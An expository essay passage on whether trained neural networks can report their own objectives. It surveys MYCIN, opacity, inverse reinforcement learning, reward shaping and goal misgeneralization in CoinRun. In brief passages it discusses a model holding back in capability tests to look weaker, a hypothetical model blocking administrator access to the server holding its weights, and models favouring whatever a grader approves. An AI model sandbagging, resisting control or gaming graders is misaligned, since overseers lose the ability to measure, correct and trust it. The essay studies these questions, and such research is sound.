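# Whether opaque learned systems can report what they optimise

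## Why a trained network contains no readable statement of its objective

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers. A training process, not a programmer, sets those numbers. It scores the network's outputs on many examples and shifts each number slightly in the direction that improves the score. Chatbots, face-recognition software and the strongest Go programs all depend on networks trained this way.

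The people who train a network know which score they used, but that does not tell them what the finished network pursues, or whether it pursues anything. They cannot look this up, because the network contains no readable statement of it. If the system can hold a conversation, they can ask it, but the reliability of its reply depends on how it produces statements about itself, and so on what it contains and can access. An older kind of artificial intelligence is a good starting point, because its builders could read its contents.

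### A program that printed its reasons

MYCIN, a program written by Stanford researchers in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules that the programmers had drawn from experts. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues give one of them, Rule 009, both in a few lines of LISP, a programming language, and in English. The English version reads that if the organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is coccus (round), there is strongly suggestive evidence, graded 0.8, that the organism is *Neisseria*. The program assembled this sentence from templates. Every rule is built from a library of 60 elements, and each element has its own English template.

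During a consultation MYCIN also kept a tree of its goals. Each node recorded a goal, the rules the program had tried in order to reach it, and which of them had failed and why. If MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY, and the program would print Rule 037. Under this rule, given the stain, shape and oxygen tolerance already established for the organism, an infection from outside the hospital was strong evidence that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moved one step up the tree and printed Rule 003, which used the family to work out the organism's identity. HOW moved down the tree. When a doctor used it to check how MYCIN had established the gram stain, the program printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

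The printouts were trustworthy because the sentence the doctor read and the instruction the machine executed were the same thing in two notations. The same was true of the program's goals, so anyone who wondered what question 15 was meant to establish could read the entry in the tree and the entry above it.

Even so, MYCIN's explanations had gaps. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes the results of an attempt to teach medical students from the rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight. The drug deposits in growing bone and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule contains neither fact, so MYCIN could cite the rule but not justify it. It also could not explain the order in which it worked. It considered whether an infection was meningitis before considering whether the meningitis was bacterial, because a rule's author had put the clauses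 in that order. It tried competing rules in numerical order, which reflected only the order in which people had entered them. Clancey later recalled that he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

So a readable program can leave out the reasons for its own rules. A physician could supply the reasons missing from MYCIN, though Clancey found that this was often slow and tentative. A trained network has no equivalent expert to consult.

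### Numbers in place of rules

The term "subsymbolic" comes from cognitive science. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) distinguishes symbolic from subsymbolic accounts of thinking. A symbolic program manipulates whole symbols that refer to things in the world, such as MYCIN's GRAMNEG. In a subsymbolic model, many finer-grained numerical elements together take the place of one symbol. A subsymbolic system is therefore one whose knowledge lies in many learned numbers, none of which stands for a rule or concept by itself.

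Smolensky's description of the machinery still fits. A network consists of units, each holding a number, with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, or weight. The influence of unit *i* on unit *j* is the value of unit *i* times the weight of the connection from *i* to *j*. In the most common design a unit adds up the influences on it and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

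a_j = f( Σ_i w_ij · a_i )

Here a_i is the value of unit *i*, w_ij is the weight, and f might be a function that replaces negative sums with zero. Input units encode the input, output units encode the result, and the hidden units between them encode neither. Modern networks arrange the hidden units in layers, with dozens in a large model, and researchers now use "activation" for the list of numbers a network computes at one layer and position while processing an input. Activations change with every input, while the weights, which hold whatever the network has learned, stay fixed after training.

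A language model is a network of this sort that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as input. For every token in its vocabulary, it outputs a probability that the token comes next. Ordinary software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Writing a paragraph of advice takes a few hundred repetitions of this process.

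In the first phase of training, the score is a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. For a language model, the usual loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If the text continues with "Paris" and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Later phases often use a reward, a number that training is meant to increase, which a human grader or a program assigns to a whole answer or a finished task. The update then makes the choices that led to high-scoring answers more probable.

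Loss and reward are formulas in the training software, which is separate from the network. When training ends, the engineers switch off that software and keep a file of weights. The file has no field for a goal and no counterpart to MYCIN's tree.

A network runs on an ordinary computer from ordinary code, but Smolensky points out that the symbols in that code stand for activation values and connection strengths. Somebody who reads every line therefore learns how the machine multiplies and adds, but nothing about medicine or Paris. To show what the numbers stand for, he describes a network that Rumelhart and McClelland built to turn English verbs into the past tense. It represented "go" as a pattern across many units, with no single unit for the word. Each unit stood for something like "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and took part in the patterns for many other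 words.

Smolensky hypothesised that a complete, formal and precise description of such a system is generally possible only at the level of the units. Descriptions in everyday concepts are still possible, but they will be incomplete, informal or approximate. His hypothesis was about human intuition, and he said that he was formulating it rather than arguing for it. It may still hold for trained networks, even if it is not true of people. If it does, it applies to the statement "This system optimises X", which is a description in everyday concepts. The statement could predict most of what the system does and still fail in cases that nobody has tried.

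### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque, in the sense used here, when all its parts can be inspected but inspecting them does not reveal why it acts as it does. The philosopher Paul Humphreys instead calls a process epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on whether claims based on it are justified. Burrell, in *How the machine thinks*, separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Opacity from the third source would remain even if a company published its weights and taught everyone the mathematics.

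That remaining opacity is also of two kinds. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot, in general, say why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. Similarly, a doctor can defend a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan, or by saying that the case looks like those of earlier patients who turned out to have cancer.

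Writers have attributed the opacity of neural networks to nearly all of their features, including size, continuous values, nonlinear functions, hidden units that correspond to nothing in particular, and training in small batches. One way to test these explanations is to add a single feature to a model that anyone can follow and see whether people can still follow it. A small decision tree that puts red cylinders and blue boxes on one pile, and blue cylinders and red boxes on the other, is nonlinear but easy to follow. A tree that sorts people by whether they are taller than five feet and older than fifteen uses continuous quantities and is just as easy to follow. A few hidden variables do no harm either, since people routinely reason with compound quantities such as momentum. But no one can follow a tree with a million nested questions, so by this test size is enough to produce inference-opacity.

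Training-opacity also arises because gradient descent processes small batches of examples in random order. The result depends on that order, which engineers usually do not record. A network with only two weights can therefore be training-opaque even though its behaviour is easy to follow. Conversely, randomly chosen weights could in principle match those produced by a long training run. That network would be as hard to understand as the trained one, despite having no training history.

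Size makes a system unreadable when its parts also mean little on their own. MYCIN was too large for anyone to hold in mind, but it could still explain single decisions, because each decision used only a handful of rules and each rule made sense alone. In a dense network, practically every weight takes part in every output, and no weight means much in isolation. Shrinking the network gives limited help. Engineers can sometimes delete 19 weights in 20 with only a small loss of performance, but a network of a million weights then still has 50,000.

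A trained network's computation is open to inspection in a way that a brain's is not. Every multiplication is explicit, and an engineer could print them all, but the printout would be hard to interpret.

### An opaque circuit with no neurons in it

This kind of opacity appears wherever a blind search shapes a device by its score. The classic demonstration, from the 1990s, involves no neural network. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by writing bits to its memory. He had a search process set the 1,800 bits that fully configure a 10 by 10 corner of cells, with the task of telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The output was meant to hold a different steady voltage for each tone.

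The task is hard because Thompson supplied no clock or external timing components. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the periods of the tones are about five orders of magnitude longer. He reports that many people thought it could not be done.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in shuffled order, and scored the string on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were made by recombining high-scoring strings and adding an average of 2.7 random changes to each. After 220 generations the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation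 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by holding cells at constant values and checking whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made performance worse, in one case severely. He suggested that they acted through the shared power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, and wrote that the gates were "not being used to 'do' logic".

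Later laboratory work on the same circuit explained only part of its behaviour. The circuit responds to the length of a single pulse, and settles on the right output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. But nothing seemed to happen in the circuit during the pulse. All its feedback loops came to rest within about 20 nanoseconds of the pulse's start, and the pulse lasted thousands of times longer than that. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The investigators worked out in detail how the loops amplify some small difference left over from the pulse, and concluded that the unconnected cells adjust sensitive time delays in neighbouring wires. They could only guess what stores the length of the pulse, perhaps a slow charge on some part of the silicon.

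The circuit's complete design fits in 225 bytes, which counts against the idea that opacity is mostly a matter of size. The comparison with a network is imperfect, because the circuit also depends on physical details of one particular chip that those bytes don't describe, whereas a network's weights and the code that runs them determine its calculations. The comparison still holds for how the two are produced. A human engineer divides a circuit into modules with separate jobs, because nobody could design it otherwise, and those divisions later serve as its explanation. A search guided only by a score, such as gradient descent, doesn't need modules and leaves no such explanation behind.

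### What training rewards and what the system pursues

Selection optimised Thompson's circuit to tell tones apart, but like a bottle cap, the circuit itself optimises nothing. Humans, by contrast, do pursue goals, though reproduction as such, which natural selection optimised them for, is seldom one of them. People want families, company, food and a good reputation, and few donate sperm or eggs, even though doing so could give them more offspring.

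A trained network may or may not have an objective of its own, so any such objective needs a separate name from the one used in training. The training objective is the score, loss or reward by which training adjusts a system. The learned objective is the outcome that the trained system's choices favour, if there is one. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this distinction standard in a 2019 paper on learned optimisation, where they called the two the base objective and the mesa-objective. They were mainly concerned with networks that internally search through possible actions and rank them against an explicitly represented goal. A system can steer towards an outcome without such a search, and the broader definition given above is enough for most purposes here.

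Designers might train a software agent to solve mazes by rewarding it whenever it reaches the exit, which in training is always a red door. They might then put it in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. If it heads skilfully for the red objects, its learned objective is evidently something like reaching red things, although it was always rewarded for reaching the exit. Both objectives fitted its behaviour in training equally well.

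A network's objective can differ from the reward used to train it because, in the standard setup, the reward is not one of the network's inputs. The agent picks its action from what it observes, and the training software then uses the reward to adjust the weights. Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that reward shapes the network's habits of choice, and that whether any of those habits aim at reward is a separate question.

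An agent can pursue a reward to which it has no direct access, though some have argued otherwise. People pursue posthumous fame, for example, which they will never observe. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and tests, so one could come to favour whatever a grader would approve. An agent that receives a running score among its inputs seems even more likely to pursue that score. Knowing the reward tells researchers the training objective, but they still have to find out which objective the agent learned.

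A trained network may have no single learned objective. It could consist of many habits that different situations trigger, with no common aim. The maze agent might go for doors in narrow corridors and for red things in open rooms. A language model can continue a pirate's monologue and then help with a tax return, and its choices may favour different things in each case. Any confident one-line answer to "what do you optimise?" would be wrong for such a system. A correct answer would have to describe how its aims vary with the circumstances, and it might be long.

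### Weights that the network cannot read

A network run in the ordinary way cannot consult its own weights. A language model receives tokens as input, and its weights act on those tokens but are never among them, much as a person's synapses take part in seeing but are not seen. MYCIN could print its rules only because its programmers had written extra code that read the rules and the goal tree as data, and a standard language model has no such code.

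If a model were given its own weights as text, the listing would be too long to read in one input. A fairly small model has seven billion weights, which even at one token per weight is far more than any current model accepts. Even if the listing fit, it would not explain what the weights do. The model would find them as opaque as a human reader does, though it could keep reading for longer. It might one day be good at investigating its own weights with the tools that outside researchers use, but it would then be studying itself from outside, as they do. Clancey's second thoughts about his printout apply here too, since a system can have a representation without having the knowledge it represents.

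A self-report is any statement a system produces about its own states, behaviour, objective or abilities. Apart from information supplied in the conversation, its content has three possible sources. For example, a user might ask a language model what it was aiming for when it recommended one of two flats.

When a model explains why it recommended a flat, its answer may come from training text. People have written a lot about why they chose a flat, so "the location and the light" is a likely continuation whatever drove the recommendation. Training text also includes much about language models, some of which developers write to teach a model how to describe itself. A model trained on the statement that it aims to be helpful will tend to repeat that statement even if it is false.

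Another possible source is the system's own visible output. The earlier conversation is part of the input, so a model that has recommended the cheaper option four times in a row can infer that it favours low prices. That inference may well be correct, but any outsider with the transcript could also make it.

The answer may instead draw on activations, the intermediate numbers the network produced while computing its recommendation. Some of these may carry information about what determined the recommendation. In most language models, later steps can draw on certain activations from earlier ones, so this information could reach the answer. Introspection here means a self-report that is accurate because it draws on the internal state it describes. It could give the system privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outsider with the same behavioural evidence lacks. A report that sounds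 plausible but does not draw on the state or process it claims to describe is a confabulation.

Introspection may be possible even though a network's weights are never among its inputs. People can report a headache without perceiving their neurons. Weights shape every activation, so a lasting disposition in the weights can leave traces in the activations, and training might happen to connect those traces with accurate words. The network's design prevents it only from reading its objective directly off the weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether an indirect route has formed. An accurate report does not settle the question, because the same words, such as "I was favouring the cheaper flat", could come from any of the three sources.

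### Three questions under one

"What does this system optimise?" tends to run together questions that need different evidence.

One question is which outcomes the system's choices favour, given its present weights and the situations it meets. There may be several answers or none, for the reasons above.

What a system optimises is different from what it could achieve if it tried. A chess program that plays to lose may be able to win, so its record of defeats is poor evidence about its strength. Conversely, a system may steadily pursue an outcome that it is too weak to bring about. Ability is also difficult for a system to report, because a network that can solve a problem may not compute, before it starts, any number that reflects whether it will succeed.

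Another question is what further training could make the system pursue. Thompson's circuit again gives a simple case, with performance standing in for pursuit. When he loaded the evolved design onto a different region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. After only 100 more generations of selection, the new region had a perfect circuit, whereas the original run had needed thousands. Measuring the circuit right after the move would have revealed the drop, but not how few generations it would take to repair the circuit.

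The same holds, with more at stake, for a network whose developers keep adjusting it after release. How it would change depends on examples nobody has chosen yet, and to some extent on their order, so its present activations cannot contain the whole answer. Even a perfectly introspective system could only forecast the effects of a training process it does not control.

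## Inferring the objective from behaviour

An observer can begin to infer which outcomes a system's choices favour by watching it choose, without access to its weights. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and a training process finds behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed this problem in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) proposed three algorithms for it and named two uses: learning a skill from an expert's demonstrations, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. People who study a trained network from outside are in much the same position as a biologist who watches a bird forage to work out what it is optimising.

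### Many rewards fit the same choices

The method treats the world as a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine how probable each next state is. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A reward function R attaches a number to each step, and the return is the total reward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

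G = R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. In the simplest version of the inverse problem, the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, assumes the policy is the best one, and has to find the reward function R.

Suppose the reward depends only on the current state, and let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the observed policy. That policy is the best one exactly when, in every state, its action leads on average to next states at least as valuable as any other action would:

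Σ P(s′ | s, observed action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, other action) V(s′)

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives this condition in a few lines from the definition of a best policy. Any reward that satisfies all the inequalities is a candidate, and there are always many. If R is zero everywhere, so is V, and every inequality holds because both sides are zero. Doubling any candidate gives another candidate.

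Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested breaking ties by choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward in any interesting case, and standard optimisation software can solve the resulting problem quickly. But the rule is only a convention, because an animal or a network could easily have an objective under which its second-best option is nearly as good as its best.

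### Reward shaping and a short corridor

A reward of zero everywhere is easy to dismiss as a candidate. Other candidates look like good objectives, and one large family of them came from work on speeding up training. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers often add small rewards along the way. These extra rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, include the example of a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in circles.

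In the paper on which those slides are based, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the episode. Then replace R with

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the bonuses along any path. The bonus at step t enters the return multiplied by γ^t, so it contributes γ^(t+1)Φ(s_(t+1)) − γ^tΦ(s_t). The positive part at each step cancels the negative part at the next. Only −Φ(s_0) is left at the beginning, and at the end a last term that is zero, because the potential of a final state is zero. (If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to nothing.) The new return is therefore

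G′ = G − Φ(s_0)

The agent cannot control its starting state, so every plan loses the same amount and the ranking of plans does not change.

A corridor runs through three rooms, from A to B to C, and entering C ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, the reward is 1 for entering C and 0 otherwise, and the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 5 and 0.

| Move | R | Bonus | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
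| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

The return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under R and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under R′. But someone who read R′ as a list of likes and dislikes would conclude that the agent wants to be in B and hates leaving it.

An agent trained on R′ would still leave B. Each step it waits there gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, which adds up to −5 if it waits forever, whereas going on to C gives −4. Walking back and forth between A and B gains nothing, because the return to A gives −5, which one step of discounting reduces to −4.5, cancelling the 4.5 the agent gained by moving to B. The cyclist, by contrast, had found a loop with a positive total reward. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures like this to bonuses that no potential can produce, and proved that any added reward not derived from a potential can change the best policy in some environment.

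Watching the agent learn may not separate the two rewards. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how good each action is. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent receiving shaped rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the plain reward but starts with estimates based on the potential. Under a broad class of policies, nobody could distinguish the two agents by their behaviour. So an agent that appears to prefer B might only have started with an optimistic estimate of B.

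### Rational agents and perverse ones

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it favours. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It divides an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to recover both R and p from it.

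Suppose p is perfectly rational and R favours cheap flats. Now define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Such a planner reliably picks the worst option. But then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A rational adviser that favours cheap flats always recommends the same flat as an adviser that favours expensive flats but recommends the one it rates worst. Testing them on more flats or in another city can't distinguish them, because the second adviser's reversed preference and reversed choice still cancel out. More generally, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner (the process that turns a reward into actions).

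A preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse adviser, even though that explanation seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this preference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. The perverse pair has only two more minus signs than the rational pair, so it is about as simple.

Some of the simplest explanations of a policy are uninformative about its objective. One combines a zero reward with a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed policy. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. Both are little longer than a description of the policy, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, since it has to reproduce the policy.

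An explanation that a person would find reasonable is probably longer. For a human subject, it would have to include biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. It would also have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would then count against the reasonable explanation.

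The argument about reasonable explanations is weaker than the one about minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture with qualitative support, and they concede that complexity depends on the programming language, so a sufficiently odd language could make the reasonable explanation the shortest. The argument about minus signs is beyond dispute, but it may not matter much when only the signs differ, because a network that computes a cost and picks the lowest is, for practical purposes, the same machine as one that computes a value and picks the highest.

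An objective is harder to infer when behaviour is inconsistent. If a model recommends the cheapest flat nine times in ten, the tenth recommendation could be a mistake, or it could reflect a preference for short commutes that didn't affect the other nine. Similarly, a system that fails a test may be unable to pass it or may prefer to fail. Different pairings of a planner with a reward classify different actions as mistakes, and behaviour alone doesn't show which classification is right.

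### Assumptions and extra environments

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and lapses, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. An algorithm needs some of these assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

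A common one in software is noisy rationality, under which the agent usually picks the better option and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · A(s, a))

Here A(s, a) measures how good action a is relative to the best available, and β measures how reliable the agent is. Under this assumption, mistakes are useful evidence. If an agent chooses X over Y nine times in ten, the gap in value between them is log 9 divided by β, or about 2.2/β. If the agent never erred, its choices would show only that X was better. In a related model, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) points out that a constant reward no longer fits every behaviour under this model, although people often cite that example as if it made every problem of inferring rewards from behaviour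 hopeless.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out, for many kinds of data, which changes to the reward would go undetected even with unlimited data. For a noisily rational agent with a known β in a known environment, the two kinds of undetectable change are potential shaping and moving reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the average the same. For example, suppose that pressing a button leads to a red room or a green room with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either room has the same average as a reward of 2 in red and 0 in green, so the two never lead to different choices. If the agent always acts optimally, still more changes go undetected, because any change that leaves the same actions optimal produces the same data.

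This ambiguity doesn't matter to an observer who needs only the best behaviour in the same environment, since any of the remaining candidates will identify it. It matters for predicting behaviour in a new environment, where the candidates can disagree. If the button now leads to the red room nine times in ten, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 1.8. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the observer's data cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by this kind of redistribution, then rewards that fit the old data can assign any average reward to every action whose consequences have changed in the new environment.

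Watching the agent in new environments can also help. In the corridor, suppose that entering B now also ends the episode, and that a second route leads from A to C through an empty room with a potential of zero. Under R, stopping at B is worth 0 and the other route 0.9. Under R′, read as a fixed list of rewards, stopping at B is worth 4.5 and the other route still 0.9. The observer could then tell which reward is right from one choice at A. The two rewards are no longer equivalent because equivalence requires a potential of zero wherever an episode ends, and B's is 5.

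Varying the environment removes some kinds of ambiguity, but it can't rule out the perverse planner or determine the scale of the reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results hold only if the agent chooses in the way the observer's model assumes. Human demonstrators rarely do, and we have no particular reason to expect that a large network would.

### Moving the coin

The observer also has to think of the right environment to try. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration, though it is now several years old and used a small game-playing network. The agent plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the far right,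 next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps, so it saw plenty of variety in everything except the position of the coin.

They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the training reward. The reward was correct, since the agent always received it for getting the coin. But going for the coin and going for the end of the level had earned the same score throughout training, as with the two objectives of the imagined maze agent and its red doors.

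The same runs fitted both "move right", the obvious description of the learned objective, and "move to the wall". To distinguish between the two, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The network also had a second component, the critic, which estimated the remaining reward and guided training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic and the component that chose actions therefore used different proxies for the coin. An observer who inferred a single objective for the whole network would have described at most one component correctly.

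When only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin far less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. The learning method matters too. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes an agent that trained with the coin always on the right and generalised to pursuing the coin after further learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin was elsewhere.

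Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Every target in training had both the colour and the shape, so nobody could have worked out from the training runs which one the agent would follow. The researchers say that other objectives might explain the same behaviour, and that finding one plausible stand-in was enough for their purposes.

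### Scoring a candidate objective

Langosco and colleagues wanted a formal way to distinguish an agent that heads competently for the wrong place from one that is lost. They compared how probable a path would be if the agent were pursuing some destination with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule that reacts to the square in front of it. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, paths that headed efficiently for the wrong square got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-directed agent. Paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route got 0.07.

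*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general score, maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a particular objective than by guessing at random. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does.

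To calculate it, the observer names a candidate objective U. For each level of success at U that is possible in the environment, they construct the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. This gives a range of imaginary agents that all pursue U with different degrees of competence and have no other tendencies. The observer then picks the imaginary agent that best predicts the real system and subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess:

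MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π_U(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

The maximum is over the imaginary agents π_U, the sum is over decisions d, and n is the number of options at each.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, then moves left or right. If it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log accuracy is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each move a probability of 0.5 would yield log 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

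The score has some sensible properties. Doubling the objective doesn't change it, and a system cannot score above zero for an outcome it cannot influence. But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since the imaginary agents include some that, like the perverse planner, try to minimise U. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give a negative score to a mouse that does worse than chance. This convention is reasonable, but it assumes that the mouse is trying to succeed.

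The score also does not reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. They see this partly as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a goal without waiting for distant consequences. But it also makes it harder to find out what the system ultimately favours.

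Without a candidate objective to test, an algorithm can search a whole class of objectives for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with a cliff, using policies that were optimal for a known reward. As they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The best score in the search stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so an objective that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the reward they were optimal for.

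### What changes with language models

A language model is much harder to score than a mouse on a grid, because an experimenter can list the places where a coin might be but can't list the possible results of a conversation. Scoring the model against the text it produces would be easy but uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues explain that, given a flexible enough class of objectives, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for favouring its own actions. The observer has to choose outcomes beyond the text, such as what a user ends up believing or whether a file still exists, and a poor choice can miss a real objective entirely. The observer must also be able to run alternative policies in the environment, so logs of past conversations are not enough.

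Sceptics think the problem is more basic. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a language model that tries to stop anyone from gaining administrator access to the server that holds its weights. They argue that one cannot say objectively whether it has this goal, because the goal could always be described more finely or more coarsely. Similarly, a mouse that approaches cheese might want this piece of cheese, any food, or cheese to keep and eat tomorrow. They also object that the usual models of goal-directedness treat other agents as part of the environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that walks away could be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and working out which requires a model of what each mouse expects of the other.

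MacDermott and colleagues already accept part of this. They describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't prove the absence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a person has to choose the variables and the environment first, but once those are settled, the score is as objective as any other measurement. For an engineer worried about administrator access, though, the finer distinctions between motives may not matter much, since they all lead to the same outcome.

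The most useful addition for language models is a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, summarised by Rajcic and Søgaard, that separates what a system favours from what it can do. The researchers first estimate a model's capabilities in controlled tests, then compute the best behaviour those capabilities allow. The gap between that and the model's actual behaviour indicates how willing it is to use its abilities for the task. This helps distinguish inability from lack of effort, but it depends on the model having tried in the capability tests. A model that held back in those tests would appear less capable than it is and fully committed to the task.

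### A system that watches itself

Suppose the CoinRun agent could talk and had a perfect record of its training, but no other information about itself. If asked what it pursues, it could report either that it always goes for the coin or that it always goes right. Every level on record supports both answers, and a longer record of the same kind would too.

If a language model recommends four cheap options and infers that it favours low prices, it is doing inverse reinforcement learning on itself. Like anyone else reading the transcript, it can't use those choices alone to distinguish a reward from a shaped version that produces the same behaviour, or to tell which choices were mistakes. It often has less evidence than researchers, who can change the environment, as in moving the coin in CoinRun, then run the model a thousand times and compare the results.

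The model could try to make up for this by generating new cases, such as a cheap flat with a terrible commute. If it infers its answer from the four earlier recommendations, it adds no new evidence. If it actually makes the choice, it produces a fifth recommendation, which an outsider could have requested. Distinguishing between the possible objectives would take evidence from inside the network, such as activations that differ between a system that tracks coins and one that tracks the right-hand edge.

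## Looking for the objective inside the network

A researcher who can read a network's activations can look for those that respond to a supposed goal, change them, and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. This has worked best in small game-playing networks, because researchers can lay the activations over a map of the game.

### Cheese in a maze

Besides the CoinRun agent, Langosco and colleagues trained networks to find cheese in a maze. One of them was trained only on mazes where the cheese was within the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, this network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks for the source of this behaviour.

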